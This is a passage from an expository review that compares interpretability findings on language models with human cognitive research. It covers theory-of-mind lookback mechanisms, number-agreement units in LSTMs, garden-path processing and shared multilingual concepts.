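Bob didn't fill the cup, so a question about what he believes it contains requires a visibility lookback as well. The model forms a visibility ID at the sentence about Bob observing Carla, and at later tokens it uses a copy of that ID to retrieve information about her. The information is probably her ordering ID, which would let the model answer "coffee" when asked about Bob and the cup. Prakash and colleagues consider this speculative, because stories with two characters can't determine what the model retrieves.

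The best evidence for the answer lookback is a patch that made the model give an answer that was wrong for both stories. In the original story, the question was about Carla's cup and the answer was "coffee", the second drink. In the other story, Carla and her cup came first and the drinks were new, so the answer was "tea", the first drink. The researchers patched the last token from the other story into the original. When they patched after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories. When they patched between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer", the first drink in the original story. In those layers, the last token evidently specified which drink to fetch rather than the drink itself.

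Researchers tested the visibility lookback by trying to change the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of a drink. They patched in activity from a story where the character could see the other character's actions. Patching the visibility sentence worked in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question worked after layer 31. Between those ranges, they had to patch both. This is expected if the model uses a lookback, because changing only the pointer or only the address would stop the two from matching.

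| Model | Accuracy when neither character sees the other | Accuracy when the story says who can see whom |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 95% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 88% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72% | 31% |
| OLMo-2-13B-Instruct | 52% | 36% |

Prakash and colleagues found the same mechanism in the first three models. They intervened only on stories the models had answered correctly, so the results don't explain the errors. With three characters and three containers, none of the three models could reliably use information about who saw whom.

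### How children and adults track beliefs

Children under about four usually say that Sally will look where the marble really is, while most four-year-olds pass, according to *BabyReasoningBench* (2026). Adults pass easily, but keeping a false belief in mind takes effort. Apperly and colleagues (2008) told adults an object's real colour and a man's false belief about that colour, then had them judge whether a picture was accurate. The adults did worse than when the man's belief was about a different object. This difference didn't depend on how long they had to read the sentences, so the difficulty seems to lie in holding and using the conflicting information rather than taking it in.

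Some experiments suggest that infants are sensitive to beliefs long before they can pass the spoken test. In 2005, Onishi and Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds looked longer when someone acted against her belief about where an object was. Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill proposed in 2009 that people have two systems for tracking beliefs. *Processing Demands Impact 3-Year-Olds' Performance in a Spontaneous-Response Task* describes the early one as fast and automatic. It tracks "registrations", which link a person to an object they have encountered and to its location and properties. The later system, which appears at about age four, can represent any belief the person could hold, but it is slow and depends on language and mental control. The early system should fail on certain problems, such as false beliefs about an object's identity.

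Much of the infant evidence has not replicated well. A 2007 study by Southgate, Senju and Csibra found that two-year-olds looked in advance to the place where a person with a false belief would search. *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity* (Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues, 2018) reports two failed attempts to reproduce this, with 48 and 78 children. Two of the original researchers then worked on *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (Kampis, Kármán and colleagues, 2021), which tested 160 toddlers. Only about half of the toddlers looked to where the person was about to act, so the method may not measure what toddlers expect.

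In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, a larger collaboration (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) tested an easier distinction, between a person who knows where something is and one who doesn't. They found the expected difference in the gaze of 703 adults but not of 521 toddlers. All these failures involve anticipatory looking, so they don't directly refute the result with 15-month-olds. But that result may have a simpler explanation. *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals* describes the proposal that infants have learned only a rule about behaviour, that people look for things where they last saw them.

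### Beliefs or only pairings

A similar doubt applies to the lookback mechanism, because nobody in the story about Bob and Carla has a false belief. Each container gets one drink and keeps it, so a character either knows what is inside or doesn't. The model could answer a question about what Bob believes is in the bottle by ignoring the word "believe" and outputting the drink he put there. The binding and answer lookbacks would work equally well for this task.

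The visibility lookback is more specific to knowledge, but it applies a rule supplied in the prompt. The prompt specified that characters form beliefs only by acting or observing an action, and that the model should answer "unknown" when a character has no belief. The main experiments are therefore good evidence that the model can work out who has access to which pairing, but weaker evidence that it represents beliefs.

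The model stores something closer to a registration, which also links a person to an object and its properties. Researchers could test this resemblance with a problem that the early human system should get wrong. Suppose Carla sees the man at table four order tea but doesn't know that he owns the restaurant. A system that tracks only registrations might wrongly represent her as believing that the owner ordered tea.

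Prakash and colleagues also ran some tests on stories from the BigToM benchmark in which a character holds a false belief. They swapped activity in Llama-3-70B-Instruct between a story in which the character saw a change and one in which the character missed it, and the model's answer changed to match. This suggests that the model also uses the visibility lookback for false beliefs. The researchers call the evidence preliminary because BigToM's stories were unsuitable for many of their other tests.

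### A switch between belief and reality

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) directly studied conflicts between belief and reality. They gave models prompts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The models could correctly complete both "Anna thinks the cup is" and "In fact the cup is". The main experiments used versions of Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 with 7 or 14 billion parameters.

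The researchers searched for small parts of the models' activity that changed the answer when swapped between prompts. One part, called the value slot, holds a colour. When they located this slot using questions about belief, it also controlled answers about reality, with 87% to 95% of its usual effect. The slot therefore doesn't distinguish what Anna believes from what is true.

A second part, the router, makes that distinction at the end of the question. The researchers copied the router's activity from a prompt about someone's belief that a different object was a third colour. They inserted it into a question that the model would normally have answered with the cup's real colour. The model always gave the colour Anna believed the cup to be, never the third colour. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the belief router reduced accuracy on belief questions from 96% to 0%, while removing random parts of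 the same size had almost no effect.

These findings may fit the lookback account. Steele and colleagues also tested beliefs that the model had to infer from what a character saw. In Qwen2.5-7B, changing who the character saw painting the cup changed the answer in 99% of cases. They think a visibility lookback fills the slot when a belief is inferred this way and that the router may be related to a lookback's pointer, but they haven't traced either connection.

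The router is better evidence than the pairings that models represent beliefs, because it selects between two colours for the same cup. But Steele and colleagues report in a companion paper that models use the same router for beliefs, fiction, counterfactuals and other times. The router may therefore be a general way to distinguish other situations from the real, present one, rather than something specific to minds.

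Neuroscientists have had to rule out the same possibility in people. They compare stories about false beliefs with stories about "false photographs", which show a scene that has since changed. Both describe something no longer true, but only the false-belief stories involve a mind. In *Taking common ground into account*, false beliefs produced more activity than false photographs did in several areas, including the temporoparietal junction on both sides of the brain, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. Bowman, Kovelman and colleagues (2015) note in *Children's belief- and desire-reasoning in the temporoparietal junction* that the right junction responds more selectively to mental states as children get older.

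The junction's exact role is disputed. A nearby area is active when something unexpected draws a person's attention, and an earlier study suggested that the two areas were the same. Scholz, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2009) used more detailed scans and concluded in *Distinct Regions of Right Temporo-Parietal Junction Are Selective for Theory of Mind* that they are separate. *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking* reports that some researchers link the junction to perspectives in general, including non-mental ones. If they are right, its function may be more like the router's than the photograph comparison suggests.

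### Criteria for belief and altered stories

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for calling a model's internal state belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree. The criteria are for a model's own beliefs, but they can be adapted to its representation of a character's belief:

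| Criterion | What it would require | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation matches what the character would believe | Several large models answer most simple stories correctly |
| Coherence | It fits with what the model represents about the character's actions | OLMo 2 13B fails some tests |
| Uniformity | The same representation works across different kinds of story | Llama-3-70B-Instruct used different parts of its activity space for CausalToM and BigToM |
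| Use | The model relies on it to answer | Patches change the answers as predicted |

Probes can test how accurately information can be read from a model's activations, but not whether the model uses that information. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), Zhu, Zhang and Wang trained linear probes on the attention heads of two models, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) identifies as Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. Many heads mainly carried information about the real situation, while a smaller group also carried information about a character's belief. Changing these representations substantially altered the models' performance on theory-of-mind questions, which is evidence that the models use them.

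Keller and Eisenmann describe Michal Kosinski's finding that GPT-4 solved about as many false-belief problems as six-year-olds. They also describe Tomer Ullman's tests of the older GPT-3.5, which used altered stories to check whether the model had learned more than the usual form of the task. In one familiar story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes the label. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the character could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still said she believed the bag held chocolate.

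*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) found a similar weakness in OLMo 2 13B. In one story, David puts wine in the garage and leaves, and Marta moves it to the fridge. For stories like this, the model usually completed "David thinks the wine is in the" correctly, with the garage. It did worse than chance on "David goes to get the wine from the", although David's belief is the same. It also tended to choose the garage after "Marta thinks the wine is in the", even though Marta had moved the wine. The word "thinks" seems to push the model towards the original location, regardless of whose belief the sentence describes.

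These results come from the model before instruction tuning, which later improved its answers to the question about where David goes. Even after that tuning, OLMo 2 13B did poorly on CausalToM, so we can infer little from its incoherence about the circuit in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Larger models also tend to do better. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), a study of 41 open models, found that sensitivity to what characters know increased with size. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors on Steele and colleagues' stories about who saw whom.

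Some people with brain damage also need a prompt to consider beliefs. *Impaired spontaneous belief inference following acquired damage* (Biervoye, Dricot and colleagues, 2016) describes two patients with damage to the left temporoparietal junction. The patients ignored another person's belief unless the researchers asked what the person thought or would do. A question about the person's next action was enough for the patients, whereas OLMo 2 13B initially needed the word "thinks".

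## Grammar-tracking units and tests on human readers

Readers have to match verbs with their subjects, just as they match characters with beliefs. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because "keys" is plural, although the singular "cabinet" is closer. Linguists call this long-distance number agreement, and they call a noun like "cabinet", which could mislead a reader, an attractor. A sentence can also nest one pair inside another:

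The **keys** that the *man* near the cabinet *holds* **are** red.

| Pair | Noun | Verb | Words between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer | keys | are | 7 |
| Inner | man | holds | 3 |

Anyone reading this sentence has to remember that "keys" is plural while using the singular "man" to check "holds".

Researchers who compare models with people usually start from a known human result and look for it in the model. For number agreement, one group instead started from a circuit in a network, used it to predict mistakes, and tested whether people make them.

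### Three units in an older network

The network was an LSTM, a recurrent design without attention heads, so its units have to carry information forward from earlier words. Each unit updates a stored value by the rule

new value = forget gate × old value + input gate × candidate value

Both gates range from 0 to 1. Suppose a unit has stored 0.8 for a plural subject, and the next noun produces a candidate value of −0.7 (all numbers here are invented). With the forget gate at 1 and the input gate at 0, the stored value stays at 0.8. With the forget gate at 0.2 and the input gate at 0.9, it becomes −0.47, and the unit no longer records that the subject is plural.

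Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied an English LSTM with 1,300 units that had learned only to predict the next word in Wikipedia text. They ablated each unit in turn and measured how often the network still preferred the right form of the verb. Two units stood out:

| Start of sentence | Intact network | Unit 776 ablated | Unit 988 ablated |
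|---|---|---|---|
| "The boy" | 100% | Little change | Little change |
| "The boy near the cars" | 87% | Little change | 54% |
| "The boys near the car" | 92% | 48% | Little change |

Unit 776 therefore stores plural number and unit 988 stores singular number. Neither matters much when the verb comes straight after its subject, because about ten other units also represent number. Those units switch to the number of each new noun, so they hold the wrong number at the verb if an attractor, a noun that differs in number from the subject, comes in between.

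The number units also need a signal for when to hold a value and when to replace it. To find its source, the researchers looked for units whose activity predicted how many phrases were still open at each word. One of them, unit 1150, became more active between the subject and its verb and less active right afterwards, even when other nouns and verbs came in between. It has unusually strong positive connections to the number units' forget gates and strong negative ones to their input gates. While it is active, the number units keep their stored values, and new nouns don't change them.

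The evidence for the syntax unit, unit 1150, is less direct than the evidence for the number units. Ablating a group of syntax-related units reduced accuracy on sentences with attractors, but ablating unit 1150 alone did not consistently reduce it to chance.

### A prediction about the inner verb

The circuit should handle nested pairs poorly. When the network reaches "man", unit 1150 is already keeping the number units' input gates closed to preserve the plural from "keys". The two number units also inhibit each other, which makes it hard to store a plural in one and a singular in the other. The short-range units therefore have to carry the number of "man", and "cabinet" can overwrite it. The network should make more errors on "holds" than on "are", the opposite of what we would expect if distance alone made agreement difficult, since "holds" is much closer to its subject.

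*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) tested this in an Italian LSTM and in Italian speakers. English was less suitable because its plural verb forms also serve as infinitives, so they are much more common than singular forms. The Italian network's most important number unit used positive values for plural and negative values for singular, so it could hold only one number at a time. Nineteen more networks, trained from different random starting points, also depended on very few units. With a plural subject and a singular attractor, ablating fewer than four units reduced accuracy to chance in every network.

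The experiment used four kinds of sentence. The results below are for the second or inner verb when its subject differed in number from the first subject.

| Kind of sentence | Example, translated | Prediction | Network | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successive, short | The son says that the boy loves… | Good | Almost no errors | Few errors |
| Successive, long | The son says that the friend next to the boy knows… | Good | Almost no errors | Few errors |
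| Nested, short | The son that the boy observes avoids… | None | Many errors, but better than chance | More errors than on the outer verb |
| Nested, long | The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids… | Poor | Worse than chance | Slightly better than chance |

In the long nested sentences, the network usually made the inner verb agree in number with the outer noun, as expected if the number units were still storing that noun's number.

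The human participants were 61 psychology students at the University of Milano-Bicocca. Each read 540 sentences over two sessions, one word every half second, and pressed a key when they noticed a mistake. A third of the sentences were acceptable, a third had one verb with the wrong number, and the rest were fillers with other kinds of mistake. The researchers counted how often people missed a wrong verb. Because only one verb was wrong, they could tell whether each miss involved the inner or outer pair.

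People found the inner verb harder, as expected from the circuit. When the two subjects differed in number, errors rose more for inner verbs than for outer ones, in both short (*p* = 0.02) and long (*p* = 0.008) nested sentences. Contrary to a second prediction, people did only a little worse when the inner pair was long, and the difference was not significant, whereas the network did much worse. Even in the hardest condition, people did slightly better than chance (*p* = 0.028).

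The comparison with chance is weaker evidence than the comparison between the inner and outer verbs. The network chose between two verb forms before reading either, while people judged a verb they had already seen. Someone who tends to accept sentences as grammatical will miss many wrong verbs even without confusing the nouns. That tendency should affect both verbs alike, so it is less likely to explain why people found the inner verb harder.

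### What the partial success tells us

The first prediction could have failed, because people might have found the outer verb harder. The result also challenges percolation theories of human agreement errors, in which an attractor's number spreads upwards through the sentence's tree of phrases and can interfere with the subject's number. For the inner verb, the attractor is the outer subject, which is higher in the tree, so its number would have to spread downwards to interfere.

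But other accounts also predict that people will struggle with the inner verb. In one memory-based model, the inner verb requires an extra retrieval and takes longer to process in simulations than the outer verb. The failed prediction was more specific to the LSTM because it followed from the network having only one reliable long-distance store. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people and the network share a weakness, but not that the same circuit causes it in both.

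Lakretz and colleagues suggest that the LSTM and people may differ in degree. The LSTM can track one long-distance pair, while people may manage two and fail at three. Sentences with three levels are nearly impossible to understand and almost never occur. Training affects how much nesting a network can handle but doesn't seem to remove the limit. *Can RNNs learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?* (2021) trained recurrent networks on artificial languages with deep nesting. The networks handled longer distances at depths they had seen, but those trained on up to five levels failed on deeper sentences.

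### Nested sentences in transformers

In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) found that transformers had similar trouble, even though a transformer's attention heads can access "man" directly and so it shouldn't need a number unit. Four sizes of GPT-2 made almost no errors on the inner verb when it directly followed its subject. When the researchers added three words between the two, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds", all four did worse than chance on that verb.

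This is weak evidence that GPT-2 has the LSTM's bottleneck. GPT-2 fell below chance only when the inner subject was singular and the other two nouns were plural, while an English LSTM also failed in the reverse case. All the models made more errors with singular subjects, so GPT-2's failure could come from a general preference for plural verbs, strengthened by the two plural nouns.

The comparison with people was also uneven, because the Italian students had instructions, 40 practice sentences in each session and feedback after every answer, while GPT-2 had no examples. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which Andrew Lampinen gave two Chinchilla models a couple of example sentences before testing them. The 7-billion-parameter model did at least as well as people, and the 70-billion-parameter model did better than people on almost all the nested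 structures. Both models improved further with eight examples. These models are much larger than GPT-2, so the examples may not account for the whole difference, but the transformer architecture clearly doesn't make the failure inevitable.

The gap between people and models has therefore reversed. Lappin attributes the newer models' advantage to their almost perfect memory for earlier words.

Researchers know less about how transformers produce agreement than about how the LSTM does. In 2021, Matthew Finlayson and colleagues intervened on neurons in GPT-2 and two other transformer families and found that the models used two distinct mechanisms for different sentence structures. This division resembles the LSTM's split between long-range and short-range units, but it doesn't show that either mechanism can hold only one grammatical number at a time.

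### Attention as memory retrieval

Cue-based retrieval, a theory of human memory, resembles attention more than it resembles an LSTM's number unit. In the version that Richard Lewis and Shravan Vasishth proposed in 2005, the verb provides cues, such as "subject" and "plural", and the reader retrieves the item in memory that matches them best. The reader doesn't keep the subject's number active until the verb arrives. Noise and similarity between items sometimes lead the reader to retrieve the wrong noun.

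An attention head searches earlier positions in a similar way. Suppose each matching cue adds one point, and that the points turn into weights as they would in an attention head. This invented example shows how much weight the wrong noun gets when a reader reaches "are":

| Sentence | Cues matched by the subject | Cues matched by the other noun | Weight on the other noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet are… | 1 | 0 | 27% |
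| The key to the cabinets are… | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| The keys to the cabinet are… | 2 | 0 | 12% |
| The keys to the cabinets are… | 2 | 1 | 27% |

In the second sentence, the attractor "cabinets" matches the plural verb and can make the mistake harder to notice. People read the words after an ungrammatical verb faster when the sentence has a plural attractor, an effect called agreement attraction. In grammatical sentences, the attractor has no such effect on reading speed, although the simple calculation gives the attractor extra weight there too. Some psychologists therefore propose that readers predict the verb's number and search memory for a match only when the verb violates the prediction.

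A language model has to predict "is" or "are" before it reads the verb, so it can't use the verb's number as a cue. Its errors in choosing a verb are errors of prediction, whereas in cue-based theories the error comes from retrieval after the verb. A model can still produce the human pattern. Soo Hyun Ryu and Richard Lewis (2021) found that GPT-2 assigned lower surprisal to an ungrammatical verb when an attractor matched it, and that similar nouns made its attention more diffuse. Cue-based retrieval predicts both results, but the diffuse attention doesn't prove that attention caused the change in surprisal.

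A transformer also has many attention heads that can search in parallel, while theories of human sentence memory usually allow far fewer retrievals at once. William Timkey and Tal Linzen (2023) built a recurrent language model with a single attention head and found that it reproduced the interference that both grammar and meaning cause in human readers. Futrell and Mahowald cite Ryu and Lewis (2025) as evidence that transformers are closer to models of human working memory than researchers had expected.

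### Features behind garden-path sentences

Sometimes readers pair the wrong noun and verb because the sentence itself misleads them. In a garden-path sentence, the beginning suggests one structure and a later word shows that it was wrong. Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026), in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, give three examples in which readers slow down at "remained":

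| Sentence | Misleading first reading | Correct reading | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm. | She found a lamb | She found that it remained calm | Smallest |
| When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm. | She attacked the lamb | She attacked, and the lamb remained calm | Middle |
| The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm. | She fed the lamb | The girl who was fed the lamb remained calm | Largest |

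Psychologists disagree about whether readers follow one structure at a time or several in parallel, and about whether they repair a wrong structure or start again.

Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, asked the same questions about Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. If a sentence begins "After the politician signed the bill", a comma next makes "the bill" the object of "signed", while "was" makes it the subject of a new clause. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activity into features much as transcoders do, to find which features moved Pythia towards each continuation.

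Many early features responded to single words. Some of these, such as a feature for "the", affected the choice even though the word doesn't favour either structure. Later features detected subjects, objects and the ends of clauses. When the researchers strengthened the subject features at "bill", switched off the object features and moved the end of the clause back to "signed", Pythia's preference reversed. Changing the same number of random features had no effect.

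Features for both readings were active in the ambiguous sentences, and a separate probe also gave both structures a substantial probability. In this respect, Pythia is more like a reader who considers several structures in parallel. However, the features don't fully explain how it chooses between them. The researchers' circuit scored 0.20 on their measure of faithfulness for one kind of sentence and 3.48 for another, where a score of 1 would mean that it reproduced the model's preference exactly.

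People often keep part of the wrong reading after the sentence ends. After reading "The boy fed the chicken smiled", many say yes when asked whether the boy fed the chicken, although someone fed it to him. Gemma-2-2B answered 71% to 83% of such questions correctly (guessing would score 50%). But it used almost none of the features that had guided its earlier predictions, and changing those features barely affected its answers. The strongest features for the questions mostly promoted "Yes" or "No" and were unrelated to sentence structure. Hanna and Mueller found no sign that Gemma either repaired its first analysis or built a new one.

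### Word probabilities and the size of the slowdown

Surprisal, or how unexpected a word is, predicts reading times well for ordinary text. To predict how much a garden-path sentence slows readers, researchers first estimate how much reading time each bit of surprisal adds in ordinary sentences. If each bit adds 4 milliseconds and "remained" has 5 more bits of surprisal in the garden-path sentence than in an unambiguous version (both numbers are invented), readers should slow down by 20 milliseconds.

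Models assign the disambiguating word a lower probability, so calculations based on them correctly predict that people slow down there, but greatly underestimate by how much. According to Zhou and colleagues, the models also fail to reproduce the order of difficulty among the three kinds of sentence.

One possible reason is that people give more weight than language models do to the grammatical part of a prediction. To test this, Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen (2022), in *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty*, estimated how predictable each word's grammatical role was and used that as a separate factor in predicting reading slowdowns. The predicted slowdowns grew but were still much too small, so improbable words and improbable grammar don't seem to account for the whole delay.

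Zhou and colleagues propose that readers slow down because they have to change their beliefs about the sentence's structure. In its simplest form, their measure is

belief update = sum over structures of *p* × log₂(*p*/*q*)

where *q* is a structure's probability before the new word and *p* its probability afterwards. If a reader's confidence in the wrong structure falls from 90% to 10%, and only one other structure is possible, the update is about 2.5 bits. If it falls from 60% to 10%, the update is about 0.8 bits. Surprisal also includes a part that has nothing to do with structure. "The dog chased the table" is more surprising than "The dog chased the cat", but "table" and "cat" change the structure in much the same way.

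Zhou and colleagues report that belief updates fit people's reading times on garden-path sentences better than surprisal does. To calculate the updates, they trained a parser, built on the language model RoBERTa, to assign probabilities to whole sentence structures while the later words were hidden. This setup imitates an experiment in which readers saw a row of dashes and revealed one word at a time, so they knew how long the sentence would be.

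That supports the idea that revising a structure adds separately to people's processing effort, but it provides little evidence about whether language models revise theirs. The parser learned explicitly to assign grammatical structures, while GPT-2 and Pythia learned only to predict words. A forward pass also takes no longer at a difficult word, so even a model that changed its analysis completely would not slow down at "remained" as a reader does.

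## Concepts shared between languages in models and in bilinguals

The LSTMs that struggled with nested sentences had each learned one language, either English or Italian. Large language models learn many languages at once, and about half the world's people speak at least two. Someone who speaks English and French could store the same knowledge twice, once under "small" and once under "petit", or connect both words to one concept. Psychologists have debated for decades which of these bilinguals do, and researchers can now look for the same difference inside a model.

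### One circuit in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Each prompt ended with an opening quotation mark, so the next token had to be the answer. The attribution graphs had three main groups of features: antonym features, which represent the operation; size features, which are active on the word for "small" and represent the operand; and features that detect the language of the text. The antonym features help turn "small" into "large", mainly by changing where attention heads attend, an effect the graphs can't show. The "large" features work across languages, and the language features help determine which word the model writes.

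The researchers then changed each part separately:

| Part of the circuit | What they put in its place | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Features for synonyms | A synonym of "small", in the language of the prompt |
| Operand | Features for "hot" | The opposite of "hot", in the language of the prompt |
| Output language | Features that detect another language | The opposite of "small", in the other language |

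The features for synonyms and for "hot" came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese, which is good evidence that the languages share these parts of the circuit. The synonym features had to be raised to an unnaturally high level, six times their original activity, but the answer began to change at about the same strength in every language.

The three circuits weren't identical. Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. The model therefore represents much the same things in each language but relies on them to different degrees. The count of 10 may understate the overlap, because pruning removes a feature from one language's graph even if its influence there is just below the cut-off.

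To find out how common shared features are, the researchers took paragraphs on many topics with their translations and measured, at each layer,

overlap = features active in both versions / features active in either

As a hypothetical example, if 100 features were active on the English version and 100 on the French, with 50 active on both, the overlap would be 50 of the 150 distinct features, or 33%. Overlap was highest in the middle layers and low in the first and last layers, which process the tokens of a particular language. It was higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese.

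### Do models think in English?

The concepts a model shares between languages could still be English concepts. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this in Llama-2, whose training text was about 90% English and only 0.13% Chinese. They gave the model tasks such as translating the French word "fleur" into Chinese. They followed the answer as it formed using the logit lens, which computes token probabilities from an earlier layer as if it were the last.

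In the 70-billion-parameter model, no word stood out in the first 40 of the 80 layers. From layer 41 to layer 70, the most likely word was the English "flower", and the Chinese word overtook it only in the last ten layers. The logit lens shows only a small part of what the model represents in the middle layers, because most of the activity there lies in directions that hardly affect the token probabilities. The result therefore doesn't establish that Llama-2 translates into English and then into Chinese. Wendler and colleagues propose that these layers represent concepts, which lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because the model learned mostly from English.

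The logit lens can also make a slight lean towards English look like complete dominance. For example, if "flower" scored 3 points higher than the Chinese word for it, it would be about 20 times as probable.

*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) goes further, claiming that models make key decisions in a representation closest to English, whatever the language of the text. In tests with French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, steering was more effective with vectors computed from English than with vectors from the language the model was reading and writing. This evidence doesn't depend on the logit lens. But a model trained on far more English may produce cleaner vectors for a concept in English, even if its representation of that concept isn't specific to any language.

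The mixture of languages in training seems to matter. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) applied the logit lens to two models reading Chinese and found mostly English in Llama-2's middle-to-upper layers, but a more varied mixture of languages in BLOOM's. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that models trained with different proportions of English developed shared representations even when no language dominated. A model can therefore share concepts between languages without using English as an intermediate.

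In Claude 3.5 Haiku, English is the default output. The shared "large" features connect more strongly to English words than to French or Chinese ones, which depend more on features for producing a word in a particular language. The features for an English quotation mark promote "large" mainly by suppressing other features that would have blocked it. Saying that this model "thinks in English" is therefore too strong, since English has its clearest advantage when the model turns concepts into words.

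### How bilinguals get from words to concepts

In their 1994 Revised Hierarchical Model, Judith Kroll and Erika Stewart proposed that a bilingual person has one store of concepts and a separate set of words for each language. In their model, beginners understand a foreign word largely through its translation in their first language, and the direct links from foreign words to concepts grow stronger with practice. Kroll and Stewart had Dutch–English bilinguals translate lists of words, and in some lists the words were grouped by meaning, such as all the fruits together. Grouping slowed translation from Dutch into English but not from English into Dutch, which suggested that people used meaning only when translating into English. Later experiments found effects of meaning in both directions.

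In the Revised Hierarchical Model, beginners reach the meaning of a second-language word through its translation in their first language. If Llama-2 used English this way, it would reach the meaning of "fleur" through the word "flower". In Wendler and colleagues' account, Llama-2 reaches the concept directly, and "flower" is only the word closest to that concept.

Ton Dijkstra and Walter van Heuven's BIA+ model (2002) describes how bilinguals recognise written words. In the model, reading a word activates similar-looking words in both languages at once, even when the reader needs only one language, and those words then activate their sounds and meanings. A separate system uses the result to carry out the reader's task.

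In 2007, Guillaume Thierry and Yan Jing Wu found evidence that when bilinguals read in one language, the other stays active. Chinese–English bilinguals read pairs of English words and judged whether they were related in meaning. In some pairs, the Chinese translations shared a character, as those of "train" and "ham" do. The participants didn't notice the shared characters, but the electrical activity of their brains was different for those pairs.

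This looks like the Llama-2 result with the languages reversed, since Chinese was active during a task in English. The human result is more specific, though, because a shared character belongs to the written or spoken word, so people must have activated Chinese words and not only concepts. The logit lens can't distinguish an English word from a concept with a similar representation. Researchers could try a version of Thierry and Wu's test on a model, using French words that are unrelated in meaning but have English translations similar in form. If that similarity affected the model's processing, it would be evidence that the model activates English words while processing French.

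With both languages active, a speaker needs some way to avoid using the wrong one. David Green proposed in 1998 that speakers inhibit the words of the language they aren't using. Meuter and Allport (1999) had bilinguals name digits while switching between languages, and found that switching into the stronger language took longer than switching into the weaker one. This makes sense if people had suppressed the stronger language more and needed time to release it. Claude 3.5 Haiku also has features that suppress words in particular languages, but a graph of one prompt can't show whether the suppression continues after the language changes, as it seems to in people.

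### A shared core with a shift for each language

Brain scans support a shared store of concepts. In 2014, João Correia and colleagues played animal names to Dutch–English bilinguals and trained a classifier to identify the animal from their brain activity while they heard one language. The classifier also worked on the other language, using activity in the left anterior temporal lobe. Catherine Chen and colleagues (2025) scanned Chinese–English bilinguals as they followed stories. The two languages shared an organisation of meaning in the cortex, but each language modified it, and some changes affected only certain groups of meanings.

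Mathewson (2026), in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, found a comparable arrangement in a 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for 200 languages. He recorded its activity for 101 basic concepts, such as "water" and "night", in 135 languages, and split the activity for each word into four parts:

activity for a word = overall average + concept + language shift + remainder

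Two languages can share a concept in a model even when their words for it are far apart, because the model may shift every word in one language by the same amount. In an invented example, a single number represents each word, with "water" at 5 and "fire" at 1, and French adds 10. Then "eau" (water) is at 15 and "feu" (fire) is at 11, so "eau" is closer to "feu" than to "water". Subtracting each language's average, 3 for English and 13 for French, puts both words for water at 2 and both words for fire at −2.

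| Share of the variation in activity | Word on its own | Word in an English sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | 44.7% | 64.4% |
| Language shift | 25.7% | 3.8% |
| Remainder | 29.6% | 31.8% |

The English sentence made the languages look more alike than they are, so the figures for single words are more reliable. In those, different concepts were on average only 1.15 times as far apart as translations of the same concept, close to the 1.01 expected by chance. After Mathewson subtracted each language's average, the ratio rose to 2.46. It was slightly higher, at 2.60, between languages with different scripts, so shared spelling can't explain the result.

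Part of the remainder is systematic. When a language's word for "man" lay away from its expected position, its word for "woman" tended to be shifted in a similar direction, and Mathewson compares this with the changes Chen and colleagues found for groups of meanings. He also found that the 40 languages with the most resources lay closer to the shared centre than the other 95, and likens this to the stronger concept links that the Revised Hierarchical Model proposes for practised languages. This second comparison is looser, because the human model is about whether people get from a word to its concept directly or through a translation, and distance from a centre doesn't show which. The language model's tokenizer also splits words less evenly in rarer languages, which could shift their positions.

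Judged by their intermediate representations, people and models both have a common core of meaning that each language modifies. The order of steps is also broadly similar, though almost any system that understands written words has to start from their forms. In NLLB-200, the average similarity between translations rose from 0.35 in the first layer to 0.86 in the eleventh of its twelve layers, so the model's representations of concepts became more alike across languages after it had processed the word forms.

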